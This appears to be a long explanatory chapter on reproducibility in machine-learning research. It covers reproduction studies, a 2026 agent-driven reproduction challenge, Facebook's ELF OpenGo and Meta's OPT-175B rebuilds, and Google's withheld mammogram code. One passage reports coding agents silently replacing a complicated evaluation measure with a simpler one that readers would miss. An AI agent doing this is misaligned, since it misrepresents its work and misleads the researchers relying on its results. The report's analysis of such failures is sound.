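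The paper by Li, Niu and Xiao is the most instructive. The team spent its full 40 hours on it, wrote the code from scratch and got through all 46 experiments. Seventeen gave identical numbers, another 17 gave different numbers with the same conclusion, and 12 disagreed with the paper. Someone who wants to use the method on a dataset from the first 34 can be fairly confident, and someone interested in the other 12 should be careful. The label "partial success" hides this, and the paper by Akay and Karaboga gets the same label with one experiment out of eight in its favour. Meanwhile the paper by Saad, Bovik and Charrier counts as a full success on the strength of a single experiment. (The team's own list of individual results calls it a partial success, but their totals follow the definition.)

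The verdict on a paper's reproducibility also depends on the materials a checker starts with. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tested 64 articles from one psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the original authors' final dataset, but only 28% of the same articles when they started from the raw data, because they had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. Quoting either figure alone as the journal's score would mislead readers.

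### How much released code helps

Edward Raff, working alone, made the largest attempt to reproduce machine-learning papers without using their original code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) draws on more than six years of his notes on papers he had tried to implement, many of them for a software library he maintains. The 255 papers dated from 1984 to 2017. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some allowance for small differences, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that standard.

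Raff then tested which of 26 features were associated with successful reproduction. He reproduced every paper that he could implement after a single reading, and reproduced papers that gave their hyperparameters more often than those that didn't. The link with readability is partly circular, since he measured readability by how many readings he needed to get a working program. Code release made no significant difference (p = 0.21). Raff never used the released code, so this result can't show whether the code itself is useful, only that authors who share code don't write noticeably clearer papers.

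Raff's success rates with and without the authors' help, 85% and 4%, come from only 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. Raff thought a reply might have made him try harder, and Pineau and colleagues suspected a selection effect. They add that involving the original authors brought no similar improvement in a large psychology project.

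The 50 papers were also unusual. Raff reproduced 23 of them (46%), compared with 139 of the other 205 (68%), which suggests that he mostly wrote to authors when he was already stuck. The 85% and 4% success rates therefore apply to hard papers, with and without the authors' help respectively.

Another of his rules probably raised the overall rate. He dropped a paper from the study if he looked at the authors' code before he had reproduced the paper. This kept the test independent, but it must have removed some of the papers he found hardest, since those are the ones where people give up and look at the code. Many of the remaining papers covered well-known algorithms, for which he could use lecture notes. His persistence also helped, as his longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. Someone with only a week would do worse than 63.5%.

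Gundersen and colleagues compared papers that had code and data with papers that had only data. Their reproduction rates were six of seven (86%) for the first group and five of fifteen (33%) for the second. They excluded some papers, including the one on AlphaGo, because they lacked the necessary data or hardware.

The definition of success is generous, but the gap is about as wide under a stricter one. If a paper counts as reproduced only when more than half of its finished experiments agreed, the rates fall to five of seven (71%) and three of fifteen (20%). Chance is harder to rule out, because Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.06 for the original figures. A gap at least this large would therefore turn up about one time in sixteen if code made no difference.

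Authors who share code are probably more careful, and the sample also favors highly cited papers. The median paper had 1,666 citations, and results that many people have built on are more likely to hold up. Gundersen and colleagues also cite three other studies in which researchers ran the authors' shared code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the results. Those studies covered different fields and used stricter tests, but they suggest that 86% is near the top of the plausible range.

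Some details in the study suggest why code helps. More than half of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, and code resolves such ambiguities. Two papers had code available only in compiled form, which a person can run but not read, and the attempts to reproduce them failed. Problems with data mattered more than untidy code. In five cases the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the authors had not explained how they split the data into training and test sets. All of these attempts failed.

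Authors now release code much more often, but seldom all of it. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues won the best paper award in the 2026 challenge for *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They sampled 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025 and had an AI agent compare each paper with its code. Eighty-seven papers came with code, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, most often missing code or a difference between what the paper describes and what the program does. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged two wrong and ten trivial. This check supports the findings the agent reported, but not the figure of eight papers, since the agent may have overlooked code that was there. Even so, a "yes" to the checklist question about code can evidently mean anything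 from a complete package to a few files.

### Agents as reproducers

The number of people willing to check papers used to limit how much checking got done. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a company that makes tools for reading research papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to help reproduce the papers of ICML 2026. A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs programs by itself. Under Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, each agent had to work through a paper's main claims one at a time and publish a logbook of its commands, outputs and files. If the authors had released no code, data or checkpoint, the agent still had to attempt the reproduction from the paper.

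Under the scoring rules of Hugging Face (2026), an automated judge gave two points for each claim that an agent fully reproduced or fully refuted, one point for a small "toy" test, and nothing otherwise. Rewarding refutation and confirmation equally was a good choice, because it gave participants no reason to prefer confirming a claim. The top entries competed for $4,000 in computing credits, and the organisers checked the winners themselves.

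The challenge ran for 19 days. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face reports that 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and found all claims verified in 266, or 12%. In 23%, it found at least one claim that an agent had refuted or that was in dispute. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

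In under three weeks these volunteers covered more than ten times as many papers as the 2019 challenge, though much less thoroughly. The 49% of papers without a verified claim may still be correct, since an agent can't verify a claim if it lacks the data or the computing power. A verified claim is also not as good as a reviewed report, because in most cases one AI system wrote the evidence and another assessed it.

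JIghomena's logbook in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* contains little evidence. It concerns AgentSelect, a benchmark for recommending a suitable AI agent for a task described in words. The participant ran one small commercial model on five mathematics problems. The model got four right, and the report compares the average length of its correct answers with the length of its wrong one. JIghomena labelled all five of the paper's claims as toy-scale tests, worth an estimated five points out of a possible ten. It is hard to see how these problems bear on whether a system recommends the right agent. At least one of the claims, that AgentSelect treats choosing an agent as a recommendation problem, describes the approach, and no experiment could refute it. The participant was open about the scale of the test, but a scoring system that awards points for each claim will attract such entries.

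If a paper's experiments used a commercial model that was not itself the subject of the research, an agent could also run them on an open model of a similar class, and the judge still counted this as a full reproduction. In the NeurIPS report's terminology, this is a test of robustness, because part of the method has changed. If the result disappears, nobody can tell whether the paper was wrong or the effect was specific to the original model. The rule worked only because developers had released open models good enough to use as substitutes.

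In *Croissant Tasks*, Omar Benjelloun of Google DeepMind, Bianco and colleagues (2026) propose a standard file format for machine-learning experiments, to give agents better instructions than a paper provides. For the leaf classifier, the file would name the test photographs, state that each answer must be "healthy" or "diseased", define accuracy as the measure to compute, and give the reported 90%. An agent reads the file and writes its own program to run the test. The goal is to check a claim without the original code, which often stops working as software libraries change.

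The researchers tried this on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025. One agent turned each paper into a file, which people checked against the paper. Another agent wrote the evaluation program from the file alone, with at most three hints from a person, while the researchers made sure it did not fetch the original code from the web. For each paper, it tested one of the models the paper had reported on. Human experts judged that this agent had implemented 97.1% of the measures correctly on average, compared with 90% for an agent that worked from the paper itself.

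On NOVA, a benchmark of brain scans, the agents scored 85.7% with the file and 50% with the paper. They scored 100% either way on the other four benchmarks, so the difference comes from a single paper and is weak evidence that the format helps. The agents' results with only the paper are more striking. On NOVA, though, they sometimes replaced a complicated measure with a simpler one, which a reader would miss without checking the program. Benjelloun and colleagues present the work as a feasibility test. They also left out training, which is harder to specify than a benchmark with a fixed dataset.

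Developers are now training AI agents to replicate papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) introduced Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that learned by replicating papers and receiving scores from an automated judge. On papers it had not trained on, Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, leading general-purpose models at the time.

### Whether cheap reimplementation weakens the case for code

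Raff suggested measuring reproducibility by how long it takes to reproduce a paper independently, and wondered whether the need to release code should depend on that time. On this view, the original code adds little if an AI agent can rebuild the experiment from the paper in an afternoon. Writing a new program is also the kind of test that Drummond preferred to rerunning the original code. Agents therefore further weaken the premise that checking a paper requires its code.

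Agents have also made released code more useful for settling disputes over failed reimplementations. A reimplementation can fail because the claim is false, the paper leaves something out, or the agent made a mistake, such as replacing a difficult measure with an easy one. For the 242 ICML 2026 papers with conflicting results, someone has to find out which team was right, and the quickest way is to compare both teams' programs with the original code. Agents make attempts easy, so they produce more of these disputes than people working by hand did.

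The audit by Iversen and colleagues would have been impossible without released code. Agents can read an unfamiliar program much faster than a volunteer reviewer can, which removes the main reason reviewers so often ignored code in 2019. They can also find where a program differs from the paper's description, even when it produces the reported number. A reimplementation can't reveal such a difference, because the new program follows the description. Agents therefore make released code more valuable for checking what the authors did, although they make it less necessary for testing a paper's idea.

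Agents do much less to replace the other artefacts. Those that rebuilt the five benchmarks still needed the test data and a model to run, either downloaded or accessed through a developer's service. The failures in the Gundersen study came largely from missing or mismatched data, which programming skill can't fix. Gundersen and colleagues were already worried about research on language models from large companies that publish neither code nor training data, because outsiders can't trace the cause of an effect in such a model.

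Computing power also limits which papers can be reproduced. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. An AI agent could write the training program for a large model today, but somebody would still have to pay for the run. For papers about large models, easier programming therefore makes the case for release depend less on code and more on the training data and weights.

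## ELF OpenGo and OPT-175B: Facebook rebuilds other labs' systems and releases the weights

Facebook's AI researchers have twice paid for training runs that most people who want to check a paper can't afford. In 2018 they rebuilt AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's AI lab DeepMind. In 2022, after the company had become Meta, they rebuilt GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Neither lab had let outsiders download the original. Both times Facebook published its own code and weights and gave reproducibility as a reason. It also argued that releasing the weights would spare other people the cost of retraining, which is a separate reason, because people who skip the retraining haven't checked that it produces the same result.

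### What DeepMind had published

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and learned Go without studying human games. That December, the preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

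AlphaZero stores what it learns about a game in the weights of a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, then plays a move it has explored often. It plays millions of games against itself. Training adjusts the weights to better predict the winner and the moves the search explored most, and the updated network plays the next games.

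At each step of the search, the program follows the move with the highest value of

V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimate for positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has followed it, and N is how often the search has followed any move from the position. The constant c controls how strongly the program favours moves it has hardly tried. Suppose a position has two legal moves. The search has followed move A 30 times, with V = 0.55 and P = 0.7, and move B 4 times, with V = 0.50 and P = 0.3. If c is 1.5, A scores 0.75 and B scores 1.02, so the program explores B next. If c is 0.1, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.53, so it explores A again. The program makes this choice many times before every move, so c has a large effect on how it plays.

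DeepMind had not published c, according to Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, the paper on Facebook's rebuild. They list several details that they found missing or ambiguous:

| Detail | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Facebook's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant c | Not given | Not given | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss, a penalty that stops parallel searches from all exploring the same move | Not given | Not given | 1.0 |
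| Recent games kept for training | 500,000 | Not given | 500,000 |
| Search steps per move in self-play | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Chips for self-play | Not given | 5,000 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) | 2,000 GPUs |

Yuandong Tian, the paper's first author, put it more bluntly in the slides for his talk *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, describing AlphaGo Zero as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". He estimated that a single GPU would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games behind the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero. He also complained that DeepMind had not shown which parts of the method mattered, or whether it would work with a different random start.

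DeepMind later filled some of the gaps with the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues published with pseudocode in *Science* in December 2018. They reported that all their independent training runs reached similar strength, which suggested the result was repeatable. This partly answered Tian's question about random starts, but only DeepMind had the code and the runs, so readers had to trust its account.

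In the preprint, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. Critics objected that DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory and a poor time limit, as Albert Silver's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018) recounts on the chess site ChessBase. They could not run a fairer match because nobody outside DeepMind had AlphaZero. They had to wait nearly a year for DeepMind to rerun it under much better conditions, with roughly the same result.

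### The rebuild and its irreproducible champion

Facebook started work on its Go program in early 2018 and named it ELF OpenGo, after ELF, its software framework for games research. When it released the program on 2 May 2018, it wrote that it wanted the work to be "both reproducible and available to AI researchers around the world" (quoted in Slashdot, *Facebook's Open-Source Go Bot Can Now Beat Professional Players*, 2018).

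The version released that day had won all 14 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and the final record was 20 to 0. ELF OpenGo ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds per move, while the professionals could think for as long as they liked.

Facebook had also matched its program against Leela Zero, then the strongest Go program that anyone could download. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) first reported that ELF OpenGo had won all 200 games. Leela Zero's developers then pointed out that the setup had given their program less time than intended. Facebook reran the match and published a corrected score of 198 to 2 the next day, whereas the chess critics had waited nearly a year. It helped that Leela Zero's developers knew their own program well, and that anyone who still had doubts could download both programs and play the match.

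Even so, nobody, including Facebook, could have reproduced the version that beat the professionals, because the team had changed the code while the model was training. Tian and colleagues decline to describe the model in detail for that reason. The team now had the same problem that had led it to rebuild DeepMind's system, which outsiders could not reproduce. Tian's timeline of the project labels the next stage "Reproduce our own progress!"

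For the second attempt, the team trained a new model from random weights, using about 2,000 GPUs to play 20 million games and eight more to adjust the weights. The run lasted 16 days, and Tian and colleagues estimated that the model became superhuman after nine. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) estimated that training took about 74 GPU-years, or 2,000 GPUs running for 13 or 14 days. This is less than the full 16 days because Facebook chose its final model from shortly before the end of the run.

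No professional played the new model in a formal match. Tian and colleagues infer that it is superhuman because it was stronger than the version that had beaten the professionals. They put the difference at about 150 points on the Elo scale used in chess and Go, which corresponds to winning roughly 70% of games against that version. The inference is sound, but it is less direct evidence than 20 wins against people.

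In the NeurIPS report's terms, Facebook tested robustness, because it wrote a new program from DeepMind's description. The rebuild confirmed DeepMind's central claim that a program can become superhuman at Go by playing itself, without studying human games. It gave little evidence about whether every run succeeds, because Facebook completed only one full run of a fixed recipe.

### What the rebuild explained and what it did not

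With a working system, Facebook could run the experiments that Tian had found missing. The team did shorter training runs with three values of c, and 1.5 clearly did best. It also varied the virtual loss and played each setting against the default of 1. The program did just as well at 0.5, but it won only 22% of its games at 0.1 and 30% at 5. Someone who rebuilt AlphaZero and guessed either number badly would have got a weaker program without knowing why.

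One of these experiments was an accident. For a time the code gave the network's move predictions 1/362 of their proper weight in training, so the network learned to predict the winner but very little about choosing moves. The program still reached the level of a good amateur before progress nearly stopped. The mistake would be hard to catch without a working version to compare against, and an outside team might have concluded that DeepMind's method produces only good amateur play and that the superhuman results came from something left out of the paper.

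Facebook could not explain some of what it saw in training. The model's strength rose and fell throughout, and the usual remedy of making smaller adjustments to the weights did not steady it. Tian and colleagues took this as a sign that nobody fully understands the method. They had also expected the model to learn the endgame first, since the result of a game is clearest there, but it learned the middle game just as quickly.

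The program also never mastered ladders, long forced chases across the board that beginners learn early. DeepMind had written that AlphaGo Zero learned them late. Facebook collected 100 ladder positions, and its program still made mistakes on them at the end of training. In a blog post, Facebook (2019) suggested that the search was partly responsible, because a ladder has only one correct sequence. If the search picks the right move 95% of the time, it gets 30 moves in a row right only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). According to Tian's slides, the program stays strong mainly by steering away from these positions. AlphaZero seems likely to have had the same weakness, since Facebook's program shares its design, but nobody outside DeepMind could test that without AlphaZero's weights.

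### Releasing games to save others the cost of playing them

In May 2018, Facebook released the code and the model that had beaten the professionals under the BSD licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. In February 2019 it added the new model, all 20 million games, about 1,500 intermediate versions from training, its set of ladder positions and the records of its matches.

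In its blog post, Facebook accepted that most researchers would be unable to reproduce its results "even with the open sourced code", because the computing was too expensive. It therefore shared the self-play games, which take most of the computing in training, along with the models that had played them. Pineau and colleagues later cited this rebuild to answer the cost objection, although Facebook had conceded that most researchers could not repeat the work.

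According to the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees professional Go in South Korea, almost every competitive professional in the country was using ELF OpenGo to analyse games by early 2019. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) studied the model alongside a network trained to imitate human games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still lists it among the open reimplementations.

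Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, used the release to evaluate KataGo, a Go program he had built with a more efficient training method. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo's final model when both programs searched the same number of positions. Wu also used the published games to estimate how much computing Facebook had needed. KataGo reached a higher level with about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of that amount.

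Wu's test still did not check Facebook's training method. He wrote that he lacked the resources to rerun either ELF OpenGo or AlphaZero, so he compared KataGo with the finished model and with his own estimate of the computation used to train it. If Facebook's run had been unusually lucky or unlucky, his factor of 50 would be inaccurate.

The release also affected Leela Zero, another rebuild. Its developers had no weights to start from, so volunteers spent years generating games on their own computers. At various points the project also trained on games from ELF OpenGo's stronger models, which Wu thinks probably sped up its learning. This was a sensible way to make a better Go program, but from then on Leela Zero was no longer an independent test of whether the method works from scratch.

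### Rebuilding GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then answer questions or continue a passage. Its largest version has 175 billion weights. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper and sold access through an API, a service that takes customers' text and returns the model's reply. Outsiders could test the model's output but could not inspect or modify the model itself.

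In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) presented Meta's response to GPT-3, a family of nine models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. Their stated aim was "to enable reproducible and responsible research at scale". They wanted to match GPT-3's sizes and, roughly, its performance, and they kept most of its published settings.

Zhang and colleagues could not use the same training data because OpenAI had not released it. They combined five existing collections, including books, news, web pages and Reddit discussions, into about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Because both the data and the code were new, OPT tested whether OpenAI's result generalises, in the NeurIPS report's terms, although Zhang and colleagues call it a replication.

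Training the largest model, OPT-175B, took about two months on 992 GPUs. Because of hardware failures, the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. The team estimates that the failures also caused at least 70 automatic restarts.

The model also became unstable, and its prediction error sometimes shot up, a problem called divergence. When this happened, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, reduced the size of the adjustments to the weights, and continued. It also capped individual adjustments more tightly, tried a simpler training algorithm before returning to the original, and moved to a newer version of the underlying software halfway through.

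These changes make the run almost impossible to repeat. The team was reacting to problems as they came up, and another group with the same code and data would see different machines fail and training become unstable at different points. Changing the code during training had also made Facebook's first Go champion irreproducible, and Tian and colleagues responded by training a new model. Meta could hardly do the same at this scale. It instead published the team's logbook, which records the problems and decisions day by day. Zhang and colleagues note that papers usually leave such details out, partly because testing the effect of each change would need many more runs. Without those runs, readers of the logbook can't tell which changes mattered.

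### Comparing OPT-175B with a model behind an API

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 16 standard language tasks, following OpenAI's published prompts as closely as they could. Without worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks. They write that it did worse on three but name only two: ARC Challenge (science questions) and MultiRC (reading comprehension). On the other three, both model families gave erratic results, probably because the tests were so small; one had only 56 questions. On a test that size, a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of more than five percentage points, so chance can easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

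Meta's team paid to run OpenAI's Davinci model through the API and could not get the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-3 on the MultiRC task. Zhang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably run the test differently. They also questioned GPT-3's scores on the WIC task, where OPT always did better, because WIC has only two possible answers and guessing should get about half of them right. They left both tasks out of their averages, which removed one comparison that favoured GPT-3 and one that favoured OPT. The claim that the two families of models perform about equally is therefore based on the other 14 tasks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OPT did slightly worse overall.

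GPT-3's weights would not have settled the MultiRC question either, because researchers probably needed OpenAI's evaluation code. That code would have been a tiny release compared with the model, and it is on the 2020 reproducibility checklist.

The API also complicated a test of hate-speech detection. OPT-175B did better than Davinci in every version of the test, and in one it scored more than twice as high (0.759 against 0.354, where 1 is perfect). Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added safety controls to the API, in which case they weren't testing the GPT-3 described in its paper. They couldn't find out, so doubt about whether a developer's server runs the published model can affect actual comparisons.

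OPT-175B did worse on other measures. It produced toxic text more often than Davinci, and on a test of social stereotypes it preferred the stereotyped sentence 69.5% of the time, against 67.2% for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on Reddit was the cause. Their main goal was to replicate GPT-3, so they did not apply the known methods for reducing toxicity, which would have made the copy less faithful. They also wrote that the technology was not ready for commercial use.

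Meta's researchers checked whether test data had leaked into OPT-175B's training data. When the model did surprisingly well on a set of test conversations, they searched the training data for the first conversation and found no match. One conversation is a small sample, but the model scored about the same on a test set that had never been published, which is good evidence against a leak. Outsiders with the weights could repeat the second check if they obtained that test set, but they could not repeat the search, because Meta did not distribute the training data.

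### What Meta released, and to whom

Meta announced the release on 3 May 2022 in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). The terms differed by item:

| Item | Who could get it |
|---|---|
| Code for training and running the models | Anyone |
| Logbook of the training run | Anyone |
| Models from 125 million to 30 billion weights | Anyone, for non-commercial use |
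| Model with 66 billion weights | The same terms, "to be released soon" according to the announcement |
| OPT-175B | Researchers whom Meta approved, for non-commercial use |
| The combined training data | Nobody outside Meta, though its sources were public |

According to the announcement, Pineau advised the project on responsible conduct, and Meta's case for releasing weights extends the one that she and others had made for code. Meta argued that paid APIs let the public talk to large models but kept full access within a few rich labs, which held back research on flaws such as bias and toxicity. It also said that researchers without direct access would struggle to design defences against harm. This argument for outside scrutiny is stronger for weights than for code, because a researcher usually has to examine a model's internals or change it to find out why it produces toxic text or to test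 a way of preventing it. The code alone would help only someone who could afford to train another OPT-175B.

Meta gave a different reason for the restrictions, saying it chose a non-commercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Four years earlier, the same lab had released a superhuman Go program under a licence that allowed almost any use, since nobody can do much harm with a Go program. For a model that writes fluent text, Meta weighed the scientific benefit against the risk of misuse and reached a compromise that depended on the model's size.

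Researchers had to apply for access to the largest model. Meta staff checked each application by hand and gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used a university or industry lab email address, and described their plans in detail. In an update on 26 July, Meta (2022) reported that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access and that it had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry labs. These figures suggest roughly one approval for every seven requests, but the true rate may well be higher, because several people at the same university might each have applied and Meta was still processing requests.

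There are good objections to this arrangement. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the research community as a whole should define harm and bias, and that release would bring more voices into the discussion, but the rules favoured people who already had publications and an institutional address. A freelance auditor, a journalist or a student at a college with no research record might have had something useful to say about toxic text, yet would have had low priority. Meta also decided who could examine its own model. Nothing suggests that it turned away critics, but it published no reasons for refusals and described no appeal process, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

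People worried about misuse could object that screening applicants offers little protection once hundreds of organisations have the weights. Meta had no technical way to recall a copy or stop someone from sharing it, as it found in 2023 when its next major language model, LLaMA, leaked. Screening probably did more to limit casual use than to stop a determined person. The release still let far more people study a model of this size than OpenAI's API did.

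Hardware also limited the use of OPT-175B. Even approved researchers needed 16 high-end GPUs to run it with Meta's code, whereas ELF OpenGo had beaten professionals on a single GPU. The 30-billion-parameter model, which anyone could download, was probably more useful to many of them.

### Release as a substitute for reproduction

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for releasing the weights to researchers. They want to enable research on the risks of language models, and to spare others the cost and carbon emissions of training their own. They estimate that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about a seventh of the 500 tonnes that another group estimated for GPT-3. Their total is about 150 tonnes when they include trial runs, smaller models and downtime. They warn that further attempts to replicate a model of this size would only add to the growing use of computing.

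The carbon argument is right about OPT itself. Meta emitted at least 75 tonnes of CO2 equivalent building something close to a model that already existed, and much of that would have been unnecessary had OpenAI released GPT-3. The argument is weaker as a forecast of what releasing OPT would save, because almost none of the 668 approved organisations could have trained a 175-billion-weight model. The release would avoid emissions only from the handful of labs that would otherwise have trained their own, and that saving has to be weighed against the electricity hundreds of new users would consume in running the model.

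The bigger difficulty is that this reason pulls against the scientific one. The original case for releasing code was that other people should be able to repeat the work. Here Meta offers the weights so that other people need not repeat it. That can be a sensible bargain when repetition costs millions of dollars, but it changes which claims outsiders can check:

| Claim | Can someone with the weights test it? | What else they would need |
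|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo plays better than professionals | Yes, by playing it | Nothing |
| ELF OpenGo learned without human games | No | A new training run; the released games and intermediate versions show part of the process |
| OPT-175B performs about as well as GPT-3 | Only OPT's scores | GPT-3 itself and OpenAI's evaluation code |
| Reddit text made OPT-175B more toxic | No | The training data and a second run without Reddit |
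| OPT-175B emitted 75 tonnes in training | No | The logbook and Meta's energy records |

It is especially uncertain whether OPT-175B's training recipe would give the same result again, because the model came from a single run with one random seed and many emergency repairs. Henderson and colleagues found that changing only the seed could make one algorithm's results look like those of two different algorithms. Language models may vary less between seeds than the simulated runners in that study, but you can't tell from a single trained model. If hundreds of groups find the same odd behaviour in OPT-175B, they have confirmed it only in that model, though the number of papers might suggest that it is common to models of this kind.

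Before OPT, people mostly had to trust OpenAI's claim that its recipe produces a model as capable as GPT-3. Meta followed a similar recipe with different code and data and got similar scores on most tasks, which is much better evidence for the recipe than GPT-3's weights would have been. If OpenAI had released those weights, Meta would have had less reason to try. Withholding a model therefore wastes computing, but it can also prompt an independent test that would not otherwise happen. That is hardly a reason to withhold, since very few organisations can afford such a rebuild, and GPT-3's weights would have allowed several other checks immediately.

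Zhang and colleagues did leave room for some reproduction. They trained the eight smaller models on the same data with similar settings, so that researchers could study the effect of size alone. A university group might be able to reassemble the training data from the public sources, repeat the filtering, and retrain the 125-million-weight model several times with different seeds. It could then compare the results with Meta's copy. Similar results would support the training recipe at that scale, but would provide little evidence about the instability in the largest run.

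In Go, people relied on the released model only temporarily. Wu's program, KataGo, needed so little computing that people could train their own versions, and he reports that several reached the level of strong human amateurs in days on a single GPU. They were repeating KataGo's method rather than Facebook's, but Wu had shown that the method was worth repeating by measuring KataGo against ELF OpenGo's weights.

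## Google's breast-cancer model and AlphaFold 3: papers published without their code

Most scientists can't respond to an unreleased system by building their own, as Facebook did, but they can complain to the journal that published the paper about it. *Nature* already had rules on sharing code when it published two Google papers without their code. The first, in January 2020, described a program that looks for breast cancer in X-rays. The second, in May 2024, described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules. Both times, other scientists objected publicly, and Google then supplied part of what they had asked for.

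### What the mammogram paper left out

Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google Health developed their program using two large collections of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from Britain and the United States. They reported that it beat radiologists in some settings and worked on populations it had not trained on. They kept the training code private because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They said their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

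Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, checked that assurance by looking for the settings a rebuilder would need. Pineau was one of the authors of this comment, which *Nature* published on 14 October 2020. Google's program combined three neural networks, and the critics could find only some of the settings for each:

| Setting | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
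|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment to the weights) | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Missing |
| Momentum (how far past adjustments carry over) | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Batch size (examples per adjustment) | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
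| Epochs (length of training) | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

The paper omitted eight of the 16 settings that applied and was unclear about another. It also left out the settings for the random changes the program made to its training images, which can affect performance considerably.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted the training code above all. They also suggested releasing the trained model and a worked example on artificial or public images. If the scans had to stay private, they wrote, Google should at least publish the model's prediction and the true label for each case, and let some trained independent investigators see the data. The list of predictions and labels is the easiest of these requests to meet, and would let a statistician recalculate the program's accuracy without seeing the scans, though it wouldn't reveal whether test scans had ended up in the training data. The critics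 concluded that without such materials, the paper was "a promotion of a closed technology".

### Google's four reasons

In a reply that *Nature* published alongside the critique by Haibe-Kains and colleagues, seven Google researchers thanked them for spotting the gaps and supplied the missing settings in an addendum to the original article. They still declined to release the code or the model, citing privacy, engineering, safety and commercial reasons.

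Privacy was a good reason to withhold the American scans. They came from a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing them with a trusted party, and Google had no right to pass them on. Any researcher could apply for access to the British scans, which were held in a database that Google had helped to fund. But the training code contains no patient data, and the critics had warned against using privacy as a reason not to release it. The reply also did not address their request for predictions and labels, which reveal far less about a patient than a scan does.

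Releasing the trained model raises a harder privacy problem, because attackers can sometimes extract information about the training data from its weights. The critics proposed differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit each patient's influence on the weights. Google would have had to retrain the model to use this method, probably with some loss of accuracy, and outsiders would have received a different model from the one in the paper.

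The engineering reason is the weakest. According to the reply, most of the work built on programs that Google had already made public. The rest mainly moved data around and managed jobs on internal computers, and was "of scant scientific value". That explains why the code wouldn't run elsewhere, but people can learn a lot from reading code they can't run. The critics had said that unpackaged code with documentation would be enough, and the 2019 NeurIPS policy accepted code that didn't run for similar reasons. The Google team had also thought its original description sufficient, though it lacked half the settings in the table.

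On safety, the Google researchers pointed out that regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device. A clinic might use a downloaded copy on patients before anyone had properly tested it, and nobody knew who would be liable for a missed cancer. This is a serious objection to posting a working model publicly, but a much weaker one to releasing training code, since a clinic would need scans, computing power and expertise to turn that code into a diagnostic tool. Google could also have run the model on scans sent in by outside hospitals, which would have directly tested its claim about new populations, but neither side raised this possibility.

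The researchers discussed commerce in two sentences of their reply, writing that medical technology "must remain a sustainable venture" and inviting a comparison with drugs and medical devices. That comparison also supports their critics, because a drug company usually protects its product with a patent, which publishes the compound and so lets other scientists test a drug they aren't allowed to sell. A licence for non-commercial research would have allowed something similar for the mammogram model, although it would not have settled the worries about safety and privacy.

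### AlphaFold 3 and its web server

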